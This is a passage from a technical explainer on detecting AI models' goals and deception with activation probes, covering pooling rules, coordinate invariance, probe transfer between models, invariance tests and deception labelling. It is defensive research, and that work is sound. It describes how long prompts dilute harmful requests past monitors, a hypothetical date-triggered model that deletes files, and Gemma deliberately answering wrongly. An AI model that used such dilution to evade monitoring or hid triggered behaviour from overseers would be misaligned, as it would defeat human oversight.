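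Each rule has its own invariances. A last-token probe uses only the last token's activation, although that activation can carry information from earlier in the text. The maximum depends only on the highest token score. An average doesn't depend on the order of the scores, and it doesn't change if one token's score rises by 3 and another's falls by 3. Reordering the words can still change the average, because moving a word changes the activations of the tokens that follow it.

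The average also dilutes short signals. Suppose ten adjacent tokens contain a harmful request and score 5 each, while ordinary tokens score −0.1. With ten ordinary tokens, the average is (50 − 1)/20 = 2.45. With 990, it is (50 − 99)/1000 = −0.049, so an alarm threshold of 0 now misses the request. The highest ten-token average is 5 in both texts. More generally, if k of n tokens score 5, the average is

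−0.1 + 5.1 × k/n

which is above 0 only if the request makes up about 2% of the text. Ten tokens are no longer enough once the text is longer than 510 tokens. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the harmful part would have to be more than 17,600 tokens long. A lower threshold would help only if harmless texts all averaged almost exactly −0.1, and real texts vary far more than that.

#### Short training texts, long prompts

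Kramár and colleagues ran into this problem while building probes to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on about 3,200 prompts, in which the attacks were shorter than 10,000 tokens, and read the activations at a layer halfway through the model. They tested the probes on very long prompts. The harmless ones were coding requests combined with whole software repositories, averaging over 900,000 tokens. They made the harmful ones by placing an attack request before, after or between the repositories.

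For each design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. They set the thresholds on the same data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. The table gives the error rates for seven of the designs.

| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
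|---|---|---|---|
| Average (linear probe) | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest moving average (linear probe) | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Maximum in training and use, 20 sets of weights | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window in use | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

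The averaging probe missed almost every long attack, as expected from the arithmetic. Attention can learn to give harmful tokens more weight, but this doesn't remove the problem, because the weights have to add up to 1 across the text. A harmful token with 400 times the weight of an ordinary one has 80% of the total weight among 100 ordinary tokens but only 0.04% among 900,000.

Taking the maximum prevents dilution, but it makes the probe sensitive to length in the other direction, because adding text can raise the maximum but never lower it. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. Real tokens aren't independent, but the false alarms in the table also increase with length.

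Windows are a compromise between an average and a maximum. Only the other tokens in its window can dilute a harmful passage, and a single stray token is averaged with its neighbours. With the scores from the earlier example, the plain average over ten tokens is 0.41 for one stray token scoring 5 and 5 for a harmful passage, while the maximum is 5 in both cases. Kramár and colleagues chose the windowed design for their further experiments. An automated search over about 2,500 designs also arrived at rules resembling a maximum, and the best of these missed 4.8% of long attacks with 1.7% false alarms.

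Training on long prompts gave slightly lower error rates on them but cost 22 times as much, because the activations didn't fit in the accelerators' memory. This suggests that attention probes can handle long prompts but don't learn to do so from short ones. On 12 other classification tasks, where the training and test texts were of the same kind, attention probes were among the best designs, with a median AUROC of 0.975, so a designer who tested only on such data would have no reason to replace them.

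The probe with a ten-token window missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, while attention missed 36% and the plain average 63%. Even when a bad intention emerges gradually, a short window can contain information about the whole conversation, because the activations of later tokens already reflect what came before.

The results have large error bars, and the differences between the best designs aren't statistically significant. The tests also covered only one kind of misuse, and the probes read only users' prompts, not the model's answers. The researchers set the thresholds on validation data with no long prompts, so a separate threshold for long prompts might have prevented some of the false alarms. Dilution and length can also cause problems for classifiers other than probes. When the researchers asked other language models to classify the prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of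 the long attacks and the cheaper Flash Lite missed 55%.

#### Combining before or after scoring

A linear probe gives the same result whether we take a plain average of the token scores or score the average activation. If we take a maximum instead, the order matters. Suppose the first number in an activation records that the model is making a payment, and the second that it is hiding something. One text has the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the model pays for something openly and keeps a birthday surprise secret. Another has (1, 1) and (0, 0), so it hides a payment. Taking the largest value of each number separately gives (1, 1) for both texts, so no probe applied afterwards can distinguish them.

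*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared maximum and average pooling in probes that detect when a model makes up facts. On raw activations, the maximum did worse than the average in nine of 12 settings. When a small neural network processed each token first, the maximum did better in all 12. In one test with Llama-3.3-70B, this change raised the maximum's AUROC from 0.880 to 0.937, while the average's stayed at about 0.91.

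### The same outputs from different numbers

A detector can also depend on the coordinates in which a model stores information, which are arbitrary. At its final layer, a language model scores every possible next token with a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, then turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose model A has the activation (2, 3), and two tokens have the weights (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their scores are 2 and 5. Model B stores the sum of A's two numbers first and A's second number second, which gives (5, 3). Its weights for the two tokens are (1, −1) and (1, 0), so their scores are again 2 and 5.

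The two models produce the same outputs whatever numbers A starts with. But a probe with weights (2, 1) gives 7 for model A and 13 for model B. To get 7 for B as well, we have to change the weights to (2, −1).

Lee and Kondor prove that at the final layer, this kind of difference is the only one possible between models with identical outputs. Let D be a set of inputs, and let h_A(x) and h_B(x) be the two models' final-layer activations for an input x, each with d numbers. If both models give every token the same score on every input in D, then

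h_B(x) = M h_A(x) + c for every x in D

where M is a fixed matrix and c a fixed vector. This is an affine map, and it is invertible, meaning that we can also calculate A's activations from B's. The theorem requires that the activations on D vary in all d dimensions and that the tokens' weights do too. The two models can have different numbers of layers.

The proof is short if the models add no constants to the token scores. Choose d tokens whose weight vectors are independent, so that none is a combination of the others. Their scores give d equations for the d numbers in the activation, and these equations have exactly one solution. Write Λ_A and Λ_B for the two models' weights for these tokens, arranged as square matrices. Since the scores are equal,

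Λ_B h_B(x) = Λ_A h_A(x), and therefore h_B(x) = Λ_B⁻¹ Λ_A h_A(x).

The matrix M = Λ_B⁻¹ Λ_A is the same for every input. The vector c appears when the models do add constants. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) give a version of the theorem for output probabilities and credit it to earlier work.

#### Which probes survive a change of coordinates?

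If a concept is detectable in model A but not in B only because B stores the same information differently, the result reflects the coordinates rather than the model. Lee and Kondor therefore look for stable families of probes, where a probe rewritten after any invertible affine map still belongs to the family. They consider families that have a fixed, finite number of adjustable coefficients and contain every weighted sum of any two of their probes. Apart from the trivial family whose only score is zero, the stable ones are exactly the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives the linear probes, and degree 2 adds squares and products such as h₁h₂.

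Sparse probes, which use only a few numbers or products, aren't stable under coordinate changes. A probe that uses only A's first number needs both of B's numbers to give the same score. If B's numbers are u and v, the single product h₁h₂ becomes (u − v)v = uv − v², which has two terms. In a test with 64 numbers, Lee and Kondor rewrote a full degree-2 probe for 20 random coordinate changes and reproduced its scores almost exactly. A probe restricted to the same 50 squares, products and single numbers as before the change did far worse than predicting the average.

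A standard neural-network probe can also be rewritten to suit new coordinates, because the weights of its first layer can absorb the change. The theorem excludes such networks because the sum of two networks with 100 units each generally needs 200 units, so it falls outside the family of 100-unit networks. This exclusion is not an argument against using them as probes. In practice, though, retraining may not find the rewritten version. When Lee and Kondor retrained probes after random coordinate changes in a small language model, the AUROC of linear probes had a standard deviation of 0.0008, compared with 0.19 for a small neural network.

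Stability is also a property of the family, not of any single probe. Linear probes are a stable family, but the probe with weights (2, 1) still gives the wrong score for model B until someone rewrites it.

### Moving monitors from Qwen to Mistral

If two models represent the same concepts in different coordinates, we should be able to translate a probe from one to the other without new labels. Lee and Kondor tried this with Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B, which come from different developers and whose outputs differ. They trained their 11 probes on Qwen-7B and ran about 21,000 different unlabelled texts through both models. They then used the paired activations to fit a linear map from Mistral's activations to the part of Qwen's activations that the probes use. With this map, the probes could score new texts that had been run only through Mistral.

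The table gives the AUROC for five concepts. As a control, the researchers also moved the probes to a Qwen-7B with random weights. The last column gives the AUROC of a simple classifier that uses counts of words and word pairs instead of activations.

| Concept | Qwen-7B | Moved to Mistral-7B | Moved to random model | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 | 0.903 |
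| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 | 0.981 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 | Not given |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 | 0.834 |
| Content needing moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 | 0.874 |

The moved sentiment and toxicity probes did about as well as new ones trained on 500 labelled examples from Mistral. The probe for jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) lost most of its value when moved. Even its original score is little evidence that it detected intent, because counting words did slightly better. Every jailbreaking attempt in the test set contained at least one of the 50 most indicative words.

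Word counts are less reliable when both classes use similar words. On a toxicity test of this kind, they fell to 0.706, while the toxicity probe scored 0.852 after a move to Qwen-3B, a smaller model from the same family. So for at least some concepts, the probes transfer more than a list of words, but none of the five concepts is a goal of the model.

#### What the map leaves out

The map covers only what the 11 probes detect, so it can lose other concepts. To test this, Lee and Kondor removed one probe at a time, refitted the map for the other ten, and tried to move the removed probe through it. On Mistral, the sentiment probe's score fell from 0.972 to 0.490, which is no better than guessing. Only 0.1% of the squared length of its weight vector lay in directions that the other probes detect.

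This percentage is an imperfect guide to how well a concept can be detected. For jailbreaking it was 17%, yet the probe scored 0.922 on Mistral through the reduced map, much better than the 0.669 it scored with its own direction included. Lee and Kondor explain the 0.922 by the overlap between jailbreaking and other concepts in the set, such as toxicity. A probe set can miss most of a concept's direction and still detect the concept through a feature that tends to accompany it. A goal detector can't safely rely on this, because the accompanying feature may be missing when the goal is present.

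A map fitted to whole activations would have kept sentiment at 0.972. Lee and Kondor still prefer the restricted map, because it gives some warning when a concept lies outside the set. In a test of 21 concepts, five had almost no overlap with the probe set but still transferred through the full map with an AUROC of at least 0.75. Lee and Kondor call these "silent failures" because, although the probes worked, an operator without labels would have had no good reason to trust them.

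### Must models with identical outputs get the same verdict?

If two models give every token the same score on every possible input, the theorem implies that every final-layer probe for one model has a counterpart for the other with the same output on each input. A final-layer detector that treats the models differently is therefore responding to their coordinates.

The proof also implies that a probe at the final layer can't find anything that isn't already in the full list of token scores, because those scores completely determine the activation. The list contains much more information than the text, since it includes scores for every token the model might have written but didn't. But if a plan doesn't affect any of the scores at a given token, the final-layer activation at that token contains no trace of it.

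At a middle layer, however, a detector might distinguish two models that calculate the same scores by different routes. Lee and Kondor say that middle layers may not follow the affine rule, and most of the probes described so far, including those of Kramár and colleagues, read such layers. Whether a detector should report a difference there depends on its purpose. Agents with different goals can behave alike until a situation leads them to act differently, but no such situation exists if their outputs are the same on every input. A bank that wants to prevent unauthorised transfers could then treat the models alike, but a developer who plans to train them further might not, because the same training could change them in different ways.

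#### Nearly identical outputs

Separately trained models almost never have exactly the same outputs, but Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version of their theorem. If the models' token scores differ by at most ε (as a root-mean-square over the inputs), then a linear map predicts one model's activations from the other's with an error of at most ε/σ, where σ measures how strongly the token scores respond to the activation direction that affects them least. With ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the error is at most 0.2. With σ = 0.01, the bound rises to 10, which may be too loose to be useful.

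Similar probabilities are a weaker condition than similar scores. Researchers usually compare probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of their ratio and gives little weight to unlikely tokens. Suppose a token has a probability of one in a million in model A and one in a trillion in model B. The logarithms differ by 13.8, but the token adds only about 0.00001 to the divergence. Nielsen and colleagues use this low weighting to construct pairs of models with arbitrarily small divergence whose final-layer activations are not even approximately related by a linear map.

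*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small enough divergence guarantees similar scores if no token's probability falls below some minimum τ. The squared difference in scores is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is over 23 million. Even a divergence of 0.001 would allow a squared difference of about 23,000.

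This matters for distillation, in which developers train a student model to match a teacher's probabilities. In image experiments, Nielsen and colleagues found that such students could match the teacher's predictions but lose concepts that a linear probe could read in the teacher. Students trained to match the raw scores preserved more of these concepts. So if a company replaces a model with a distilled copy whose answers look the same, it can't assume that a change of coordinates will be enough to make its old probes work on the copy.

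#### Agreement on the tested inputs

The theorem also applies only to the inputs in D, and nobody can test every input. Suppose models A and B use the same token weights, and on the tested inputs both produce the final-layer activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The conditions of the theorem hold, and the map between the models leaves every activation unchanged. Both models then receive a message with a date that appeared in none of the tests. Model A produces (1, 0) and carries on as usual. The map predicts (1, 0) for model B too, but B produces (0, −1) and starts to delete files. This is consistent with the theorem because the new message was never in D, and if we add it, the models no longer have identical outputs.

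In the transfer experiments, one map failed outside the inputs used to fit it. When Lee and Kondor fitted the map from Qwen-7B to Qwen-3B using only film reviews, the sentiment probe scored 0.966 on the smaller model. The toxicity probe scored 0.596, compared with 0.905 for a map fitted to all the texts, and the jailbreaking probe scored 0.523, compared with 0.942. Film reviews rarely involve toxicity or jailbreaking, so they contain little information about how the two models' activations for those concepts correspond.

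Ideally, a goal detector would tell models A and B apart before the date arrives. It can't do this from the final layer on the tested inputs alone, because the two models' activations there are identical. As with the CoinRun agents, a researcher has to find an input on which the outputs differ or look at an earlier layer. Model B may check the date in every message, and a probe could in principle detect that check even when the result doesn't affect the output.

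## How can the desired invariances be written down and tested?

Developers can write down what a goal detector should do as two lists, one of changes that must not move the verdict and one of changes that must. Each entry also needs a tolerance, because no real detector gets every case right. Suppose a bank wants an alarm whenever its AI agent is trying to send a client's money to an outsider. Rosa is a client, Martin is an outsider, and the instruction "Move Rosa's savings into Martin's account" should raise the alarm. Part of the specification might look like this:

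| List | Change to the instruction | Correct verdict afterwards | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must not move the verdict | Paraphrase | Alarm | 2% |
| Must not move the verdict | Translation | Alarm | 5% |
| Must not move the verdict | Another outsider instead of Martin | Alarm | 2% |
| Must move the verdict | Negation | No alarm | 5% |
| Must move the verdict | Rosa's second account instead of Martin's | No alarm | 5% |

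Which edits go on each list depends on the detector's job. Replacing Martin with another outsider gives the agent a different goal, but the bank wants an alarm in both cases, so this edit belongs on the first list, with the edits that shouldn't change the detector's output. For disputed edits such as quotation and role-play, the designer has to pick a list or state that the specification doesn't cover them.

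Some entries need a second tolerance, for changes in the score. A limit on the average change would detect a layout that raises every score, even if few verdicts change on a test set of clear cases.

### Matched pairs

To test an entry, researchers make matched pairs of texts that differ only by the change in question. They run both texts through the model, score the activations, and count the pair as passed if both of the detector's verdicts are correct. Checking only whether the verdicts agree would be too lenient, because a detector that misses both an instruction and its paraphrase would pass.

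Suppose the bank's detector has in fact learned to react to any mention of moving savings. With an alarm threshold of 0.5 and 50 pairs of each kind, its scorecard could be:

| Pair | Typical scores | Correct verdicts | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and paraphrase | 0.91 and 0.89 | Alarm, alarm | 50 of 50 |
| Original and negation | 0.91 and 0.90 | Alarm, no alarm | 0 of 50 |

The overall pass rate is 50%, but it depends on the mix of pairs. With 90 paraphrase pairs and 10 negation pairs, the same detector would pass 90%. Each kind of change therefore needs its own pass mark. A detector that flagged every text would get the same results, so the test set should also include unrelated harmless texts, such as a question about opening hours.

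Even passing all 50 paraphrase pairs doesn't show that the detector meets its 2% tolerance. A detector with a true failure rate of 5% would still have about an 8% chance of passing 50 randomly chosen pairs. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2% would take about 150 pairs without a failure, and showing that it is below 1% would take about 300.

*UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to find misleading features in text classifiers. The method compares the classifier's probability for a label before and after an edit removes a suspected feature. It then averages the shift over all pairs of original and edited texts and uses a paired t-test to check whether chance could explain it. The average is suitable there because the shift should go in a known direction. For paraphrases it could mislead, since a detector whose score rises by 0.3 on half the pairs and falls by 0.3 on the other half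 has an average shift of zero. The average absolute shift would be 0.3.

It is more useful to check whether the whole confidence interval for the shift lies within the tolerance than to test whether the shift is statistically significant. With thousands of pairs, a harmless shift of 0.001 can be significant, while a serious shift may not be significant if there are only five pairs.

### Counterfactual invariance

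Some pairs are hard to make. No simple edit turns a customer's chat into a role-play while leaving everything else as it was. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, asked what we can test without such pairs. They write X for the input and Z for something that should not affect the prediction, such as style. X(z) is the input we would have seen if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. They call f counterfactually invariant to Z when changing Z alone never alters the prediction:

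f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

apart from cases with zero probability. This is the earlier definition of invariance, with the set of changes T now defined as changes to Z. In ordinary data, we see each text with only one value of Z, so we can't check the equation directly. But if it holds, it leaves traces in the data, and these depend on what causes what.

In film reviews, suppose the label Y is the reviewer's star rating. The reviewer writes the text to explain the rating, so the label causes the input. The film's genre, Z, also affects the text, for example through actors' names. An invariant predictor uses only the part of the text that genre does not affect. Among reviews with the same rating, its output should then be independent of genre.

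In another case, the input causes the label, as when readers of a product review decide from its text whether to mark it as helpful. Let Z be whether the review is positive or negative. Books may get more positive reviews, and people who buy books may click "helpful" more often, so the type of product would be a common cause of Z and the label. An invariant predictor's output should then have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews, without first grouping them by label.

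| Causal direction | Why the label and Z are associated | What an invariant predictor must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the input | Common cause or selective data collection | Same scores for every Z among examples with the same label |
| The input causes the label | Common cause | Same scores for every Z overall |
| The input causes the label | Selective data collection | Same scores for every Z among examples with the same label |

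The last row needs the further assumption that, once we know Z, the part of the input that Z doesn't affect contains everything useful for predicting the label.

A predictor generally can't satisfy both conditions at once, so the tester's choice between them matters. Veitch and colleagues trained the language model BERT to predict from Amazon reviews whether a product was tagged "Clothing". The product's category influences the text, so the same-label condition applies. They penalised some versions of the model for violating that condition and others for violating the overall one. Then they swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews, which should not affect the category. The same-label penalty made the model's predictions more stable, while the overall penalty made them less stable than no penalty did.

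### Which structure fits a goal?

An AI model's goal helps produce its activations, much as a reviewer's opinion produces the review. This suggests the same-label condition, under which the detector's scores should have the same distribution in formal and casual transcripts when the model has the same goal.

Which condition a detector needs is less clear when the label doesn't record the model's goal. If a judge reads a conversation and decides whether it contains harmful content, the text causes the label, as with helpful reviews. A detector trained on such labels may need the overall condition, depending on how style and harm became associated in the data.

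Role-play adds a complication because it can cause deception as well as accompany it. If a role-play prompt gives the model a reason to lie, changing the prompt may change the goal, and the verdict should then change too. Role-play should affect the verdict only through the goal, so the scores should not vary with role-play when the goal is held fixed. Veitch and colleagues' diagrams don't include an arrow from Z (here, role-play) to the label, but their reasoning extends to this case.

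#### Equal numbers of alarms

Choosing the overall condition by mistake can ruin a detector. Suppose deception occurs in 40% of role-play transcripts and 2% of ordinary chats. A designer who wants the detector to ignore role-play requires it to flag the same share of both.

In any group of transcripts, the detector's errors are its false alarms plus its misses. The share it flags is the true share of deception, plus the false alarms, minus the misses. The gap between these two shares is therefore the difference between false alarms and misses, which can't be larger than their sum:

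error rate ≥ |share flagged − share deceptive|

If the detector flags a share r of both groups, its two error rates add up to at least

|r − 0.40| + |r − 0.02| ≥ 0.38

No choice of r avoids this. If the detector flags 2% of each group, it misses at least 38 of the 40 deceptive transcripts in every 100 role-plays. If it flags 40%, it raises at least 38 false alarms in every 100 chats. If it flags 21%, it misclassifies at least 19% of each group. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves this result for any classifier that must flag two groups of people at the same rate, however it works.

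Zhao and Gordon also warn that the overall error rate can hide the damage when one group is small. If only 5% of the bank's transcripts are role-plays, a detector that flags 2% of both groups could have an overall error rate of 1.9% while missing 95% of the deception in role-plays.

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) discusses the alternative of requiring equal error rates in both groups, which doesn't rule out a perfect classifier. This requirement is too weak for rare events. A detector could reach a 2% error rate in chats by never raising an alarm there, but to reach the same rate in role-plays it would have to catch at least 95% of the deceptive ones.

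The same-label condition avoids both problems. Applied to verdicts, it is known as equalized odds, and it requires the detector to catch the same share of deceptive transcripts in both groups and to wrongly flag the same share of honest ones. A perfect detector meets it while flagging 40% of role-plays and 2% of chats.

Alarms will still be less reliable in ordinary chats than in role-plays. If the detector catches 90% of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones in both groups, about 98% of its alarms in role-plays are correct, but only 65% of those in chats. Zhao and Gordon cite a proof that when deception is more common in one group, an imperfect detector can't equalise both the share of alarms that are correct and the shares of deceptive and honest transcripts that it flags. Operators should therefore expect a larger share of the alarms they check from ordinary chats to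 be false.

### Equal rates can hide unstable verdicts

A detector can pass the same-label test without being invariant. For example, a test set might contain 100 deceptive transcripts, half about medicine and half about finance, with equal numbers of formal and casual ones in each half. A detector that flags only the formal transcripts about medicine and the casual ones about finance would catch half of each style, so it would pass. But rewriting any of these transcripts in the other style would change the verdict.

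Counterfactual invariance implies conditions of the kind in the table, but Fawkes and Evans (2023) proved in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that satisfying these conditions puts no limit on how often individual verdicts change. Veitch and colleagues also point out that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Still, enforcing the right condition made predictions more stable in their experiments. In one experiment, they marked the words "the" and "a" in each review with a meaningless tag that was correlated with the rating. With the right penalty, switching the tag changed the predicted rating in only 1.4% of reviews.

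A tester can use group rates to reject a detector, but needs matched pairs to show that the detector's verdicts are stable. Group rates are still useful because a tester can compute them from natural transcripts that nobody knows how to edit into matched pairs.

Another result from Fawkes and Evans favours tolerances over exact rules. In almost all causal models with discrete variables, a predictor can be perfectly invariant to Z only if it uses nothing that Z affects. If Z affects every available variable, the only invariant predictors are those that always give the same answer. The theorem doesn't apply directly to activations, which take nearly continuous values. But a change of style probably affects most of a model's activations to some degree, so a designer who required scores not to move at all might be left with a detector that gives every input the same score.

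### Does a consistency rule identify the right concept?

The tests so far need labels, or at least edits whose effect on the goal we know. We can instead write down a logical rule that the target concept must obey and search the activations for something that obeys it. Burns, Ye and colleagues tried this for truth in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), using the rule that a statement and its negation must get opposite verdicts.

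They took a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and made two versions, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". A probe then gave each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Burns and colleagues trained the probe, without any labels, to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second term rewards it for confidently rejecting one of the answers. Before training, the researchers subtracted the average activation of all "Yes" versions from the activation of each one, and did the same for "No", so that the probe couldn't just detect the last word.

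The probe was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When a prompt began with a series of wrong answers meant to mislead the models, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 80%.

These results made it plausible that the rule had singled out truth. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the rule perfectly. Let h be 1 if a question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and set

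p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

Suppose the feature h is 1 if the question contains the letter z and 0 otherwise. For "Are zebras mammals?", h is 1, so p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0. Both terms of the loss are zero, and the answer is correct. For "Are cats mammals?", h is 0, so p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1. Both terms are zero again, but the answer is wrong. This probe therefore gets the same loss as one that tracks the truth perfectly.

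The rule also doesn't determine which verdict means "true". Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ for every question reverses every answer but leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues dealt with this in their evaluation by reporting the more accurate of the two readings.

#### Bananas, sheds and Alice

The proof shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on judging whether film reviews were positive. When they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes had instead learned to distinguish prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

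In a more realistic version, each prompt gave a character called Alice a randomly chosen opinion, and the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's. In a third version, the prompt described Alice as someone who gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes trained with Burns and colleagues' method then reproduced her wrong answers when the topic was a company, while doing well on other topics.

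Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes may not represent Alice's beliefs. In the version with stated opinions, a probe could succeed by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the one in Alice's opinion. Whether it detected Alice's beliefs or only this match, the probe had found something other than the review's sentiment. Probes trained with labels worked well in all the experiments.

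A goal detector could pass every negation pair while tracking the goal of someone other than the model. "The model is trying to help Rosa" and "The model is not trying to help Rosa" should get opposite verdicts, but so should the corresponding statements about the user, an attacker or a character in a story.

A specification can deal with known rivals by adding pairs that separate them from the target. For the film reviews, changing Alice's opinion belongs on the first list and changing the review on the second. For the bank, the first list could include changes to what a customer wants while the agent's own aim stays the same. However, nobody can list every rival. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because this helps them predict text.

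### Who decides what the goal was?

Even the best pairs are useful only if someone can say what the model's goal was in each text. Smith and colleagues argue that, for deception, researchers don't yet have enough examples they can label with confidence.

One difficulty is distinguishing a plan from a habit. For example, a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet and then plays in the garden may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation. Researchers can run similar tests on language models by editing the prompt to change what the model believes and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

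When a model gives a wrong answer to a question it normally gets right, it may look like a lie but have another explanation. Smith and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B with a prompt in which a user asks a question about viruses, says that the correct answer will help them build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. The model often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to announce it, so it may have been looking for a compromise between refusing and following the instruction. Smith and colleagues concede that it could also have wanted to deceive and been unable to leave out the disclaimer.

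Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini's claim to be Qwen would be a lie if it still believed it was Gemini, but the researchers found it very hard to talk the model out of the claim. When the prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", telling the model to stop role-playing was enough to return it to its usual identity. "I am Qwen" may therefore be sincere after the first prompt and a pretence after the second, and a tester who gave both the same label could penalise a detector for correctly telling them apart.

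#### When labelling methods disagree

Smith and colleagues also compared two ways of labelling the same transcripts. MASK, a benchmark for honesty, checks whether a model contradicts one chosen statement. In one example, a church's AI assistant is asked about rodents in the building. It admits the problem but invents reassuring details, such as that the rodents stay well away from the main hall. MASK labels this honest because the assistant did not deny that the staff knew about the rodents. A language model that judged the whole transcript labelled it deceptive. The two methods often gave different labels, and when the researchers read the transcripts themselves, they frequently agreed with the language model.

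Label errors matter less for MASK's original purpose, comparing how honest different models are overall. But testing a detector requires correct labels for individual transcripts. If 10% of the labels in a set of pairs are wrong, even a perfect detector will fail to meet a 5% tolerance.

If the labels come from the model's written reasoning, there is rarely doubt about whether the model intended to mislead. But the test set would then leave out the cases where the model never states its intention, and probes did worst on those cases.

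Smith and colleagues also suggest a test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally good players compete in a game that rewards lying, and only one has the lie detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector must be providing useful information. But the detector might only have learned each player's role, so researchers would have to repeat the test with different games. Current models may also need private notes to lie well, and a player who could read the other's notes wouldn't need a detector.

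### Measuring what an edit does

The most direct way to find out how editing a prompt affects a model's behaviour is to try the edit many times. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, an automated system for doing this. CHIVE collects 30 responses from a model to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. A second model looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses and defines it with a yes-or-no question, which stays the same throughout the investigation. An AI agent then edits the prompt repeatedly to find the cause, collecting 30 new responses after each edit.

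In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min). It wrongly described "max" as the largest possible result in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the names had apparently caused it.

#### Setting the tolerances

Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency moves by at most 15. They discard everything in between. A specification for a goal detector could likewise put edits that clearly change the behaviour on one list and edits that clearly don't on another, and leave out doubtful cases.

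The right cut-offs depend on the number of responses. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a version of CHIVE with only 10 responses per prompt, and one of its datasets keeps edits that moved the frequency by at least 50 points or at most 10. If a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect on it, the measured frequency still has about a 4% chance of changing by 50 points or more with 10 responses before and after the edit, compared with less than 0.02% with 30. The smaller sample also wastes more data, because an edit with no effect stays within the 10-point limit only about half the time, compared with about 75% of the time for the 15-point limit with 30 responses.

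Karvonen and colleagues also checked the quality of the edits, which matters just as much for matched pairs. A language model described each edit without knowing its result and flagged those that had changed more than one thing. An agent then redid each edit from its description, to check that the effect did not depend on incidental wording. Each check removed about 10% of the cases. A full investigation cost about $2, so a developer could afford thousands.

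#### Can activations predict the results?

The researchers then tested whether reading a model's activations helps predict what an edit will do. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could use one of three tools that describe activations, including the kind that translates them into sentences. None of the tools improved its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

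These tools are not goal detectors, and most of the behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices, not hidden plans. In earlier tests, similar tools helped uncover behaviour that researchers had trained into a model. The result is still a reason to compare any goal detector with a good reader of the transcript. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on such tools as suggestive and, where possible, testing them by changing the prompt or the activations.

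#### From behaviour to goals

CHIVE's measurements label behaviour, which can change without a change of goal. Renaming the inputs of randomNum almost eliminated Gemma's error, but the model was presumably trying to explain the program correctly both before and after. Two agents can also behave alike while pursuing different goals, as in CoinRun, so researchers need edits for which rival explanations predict different behaviour.

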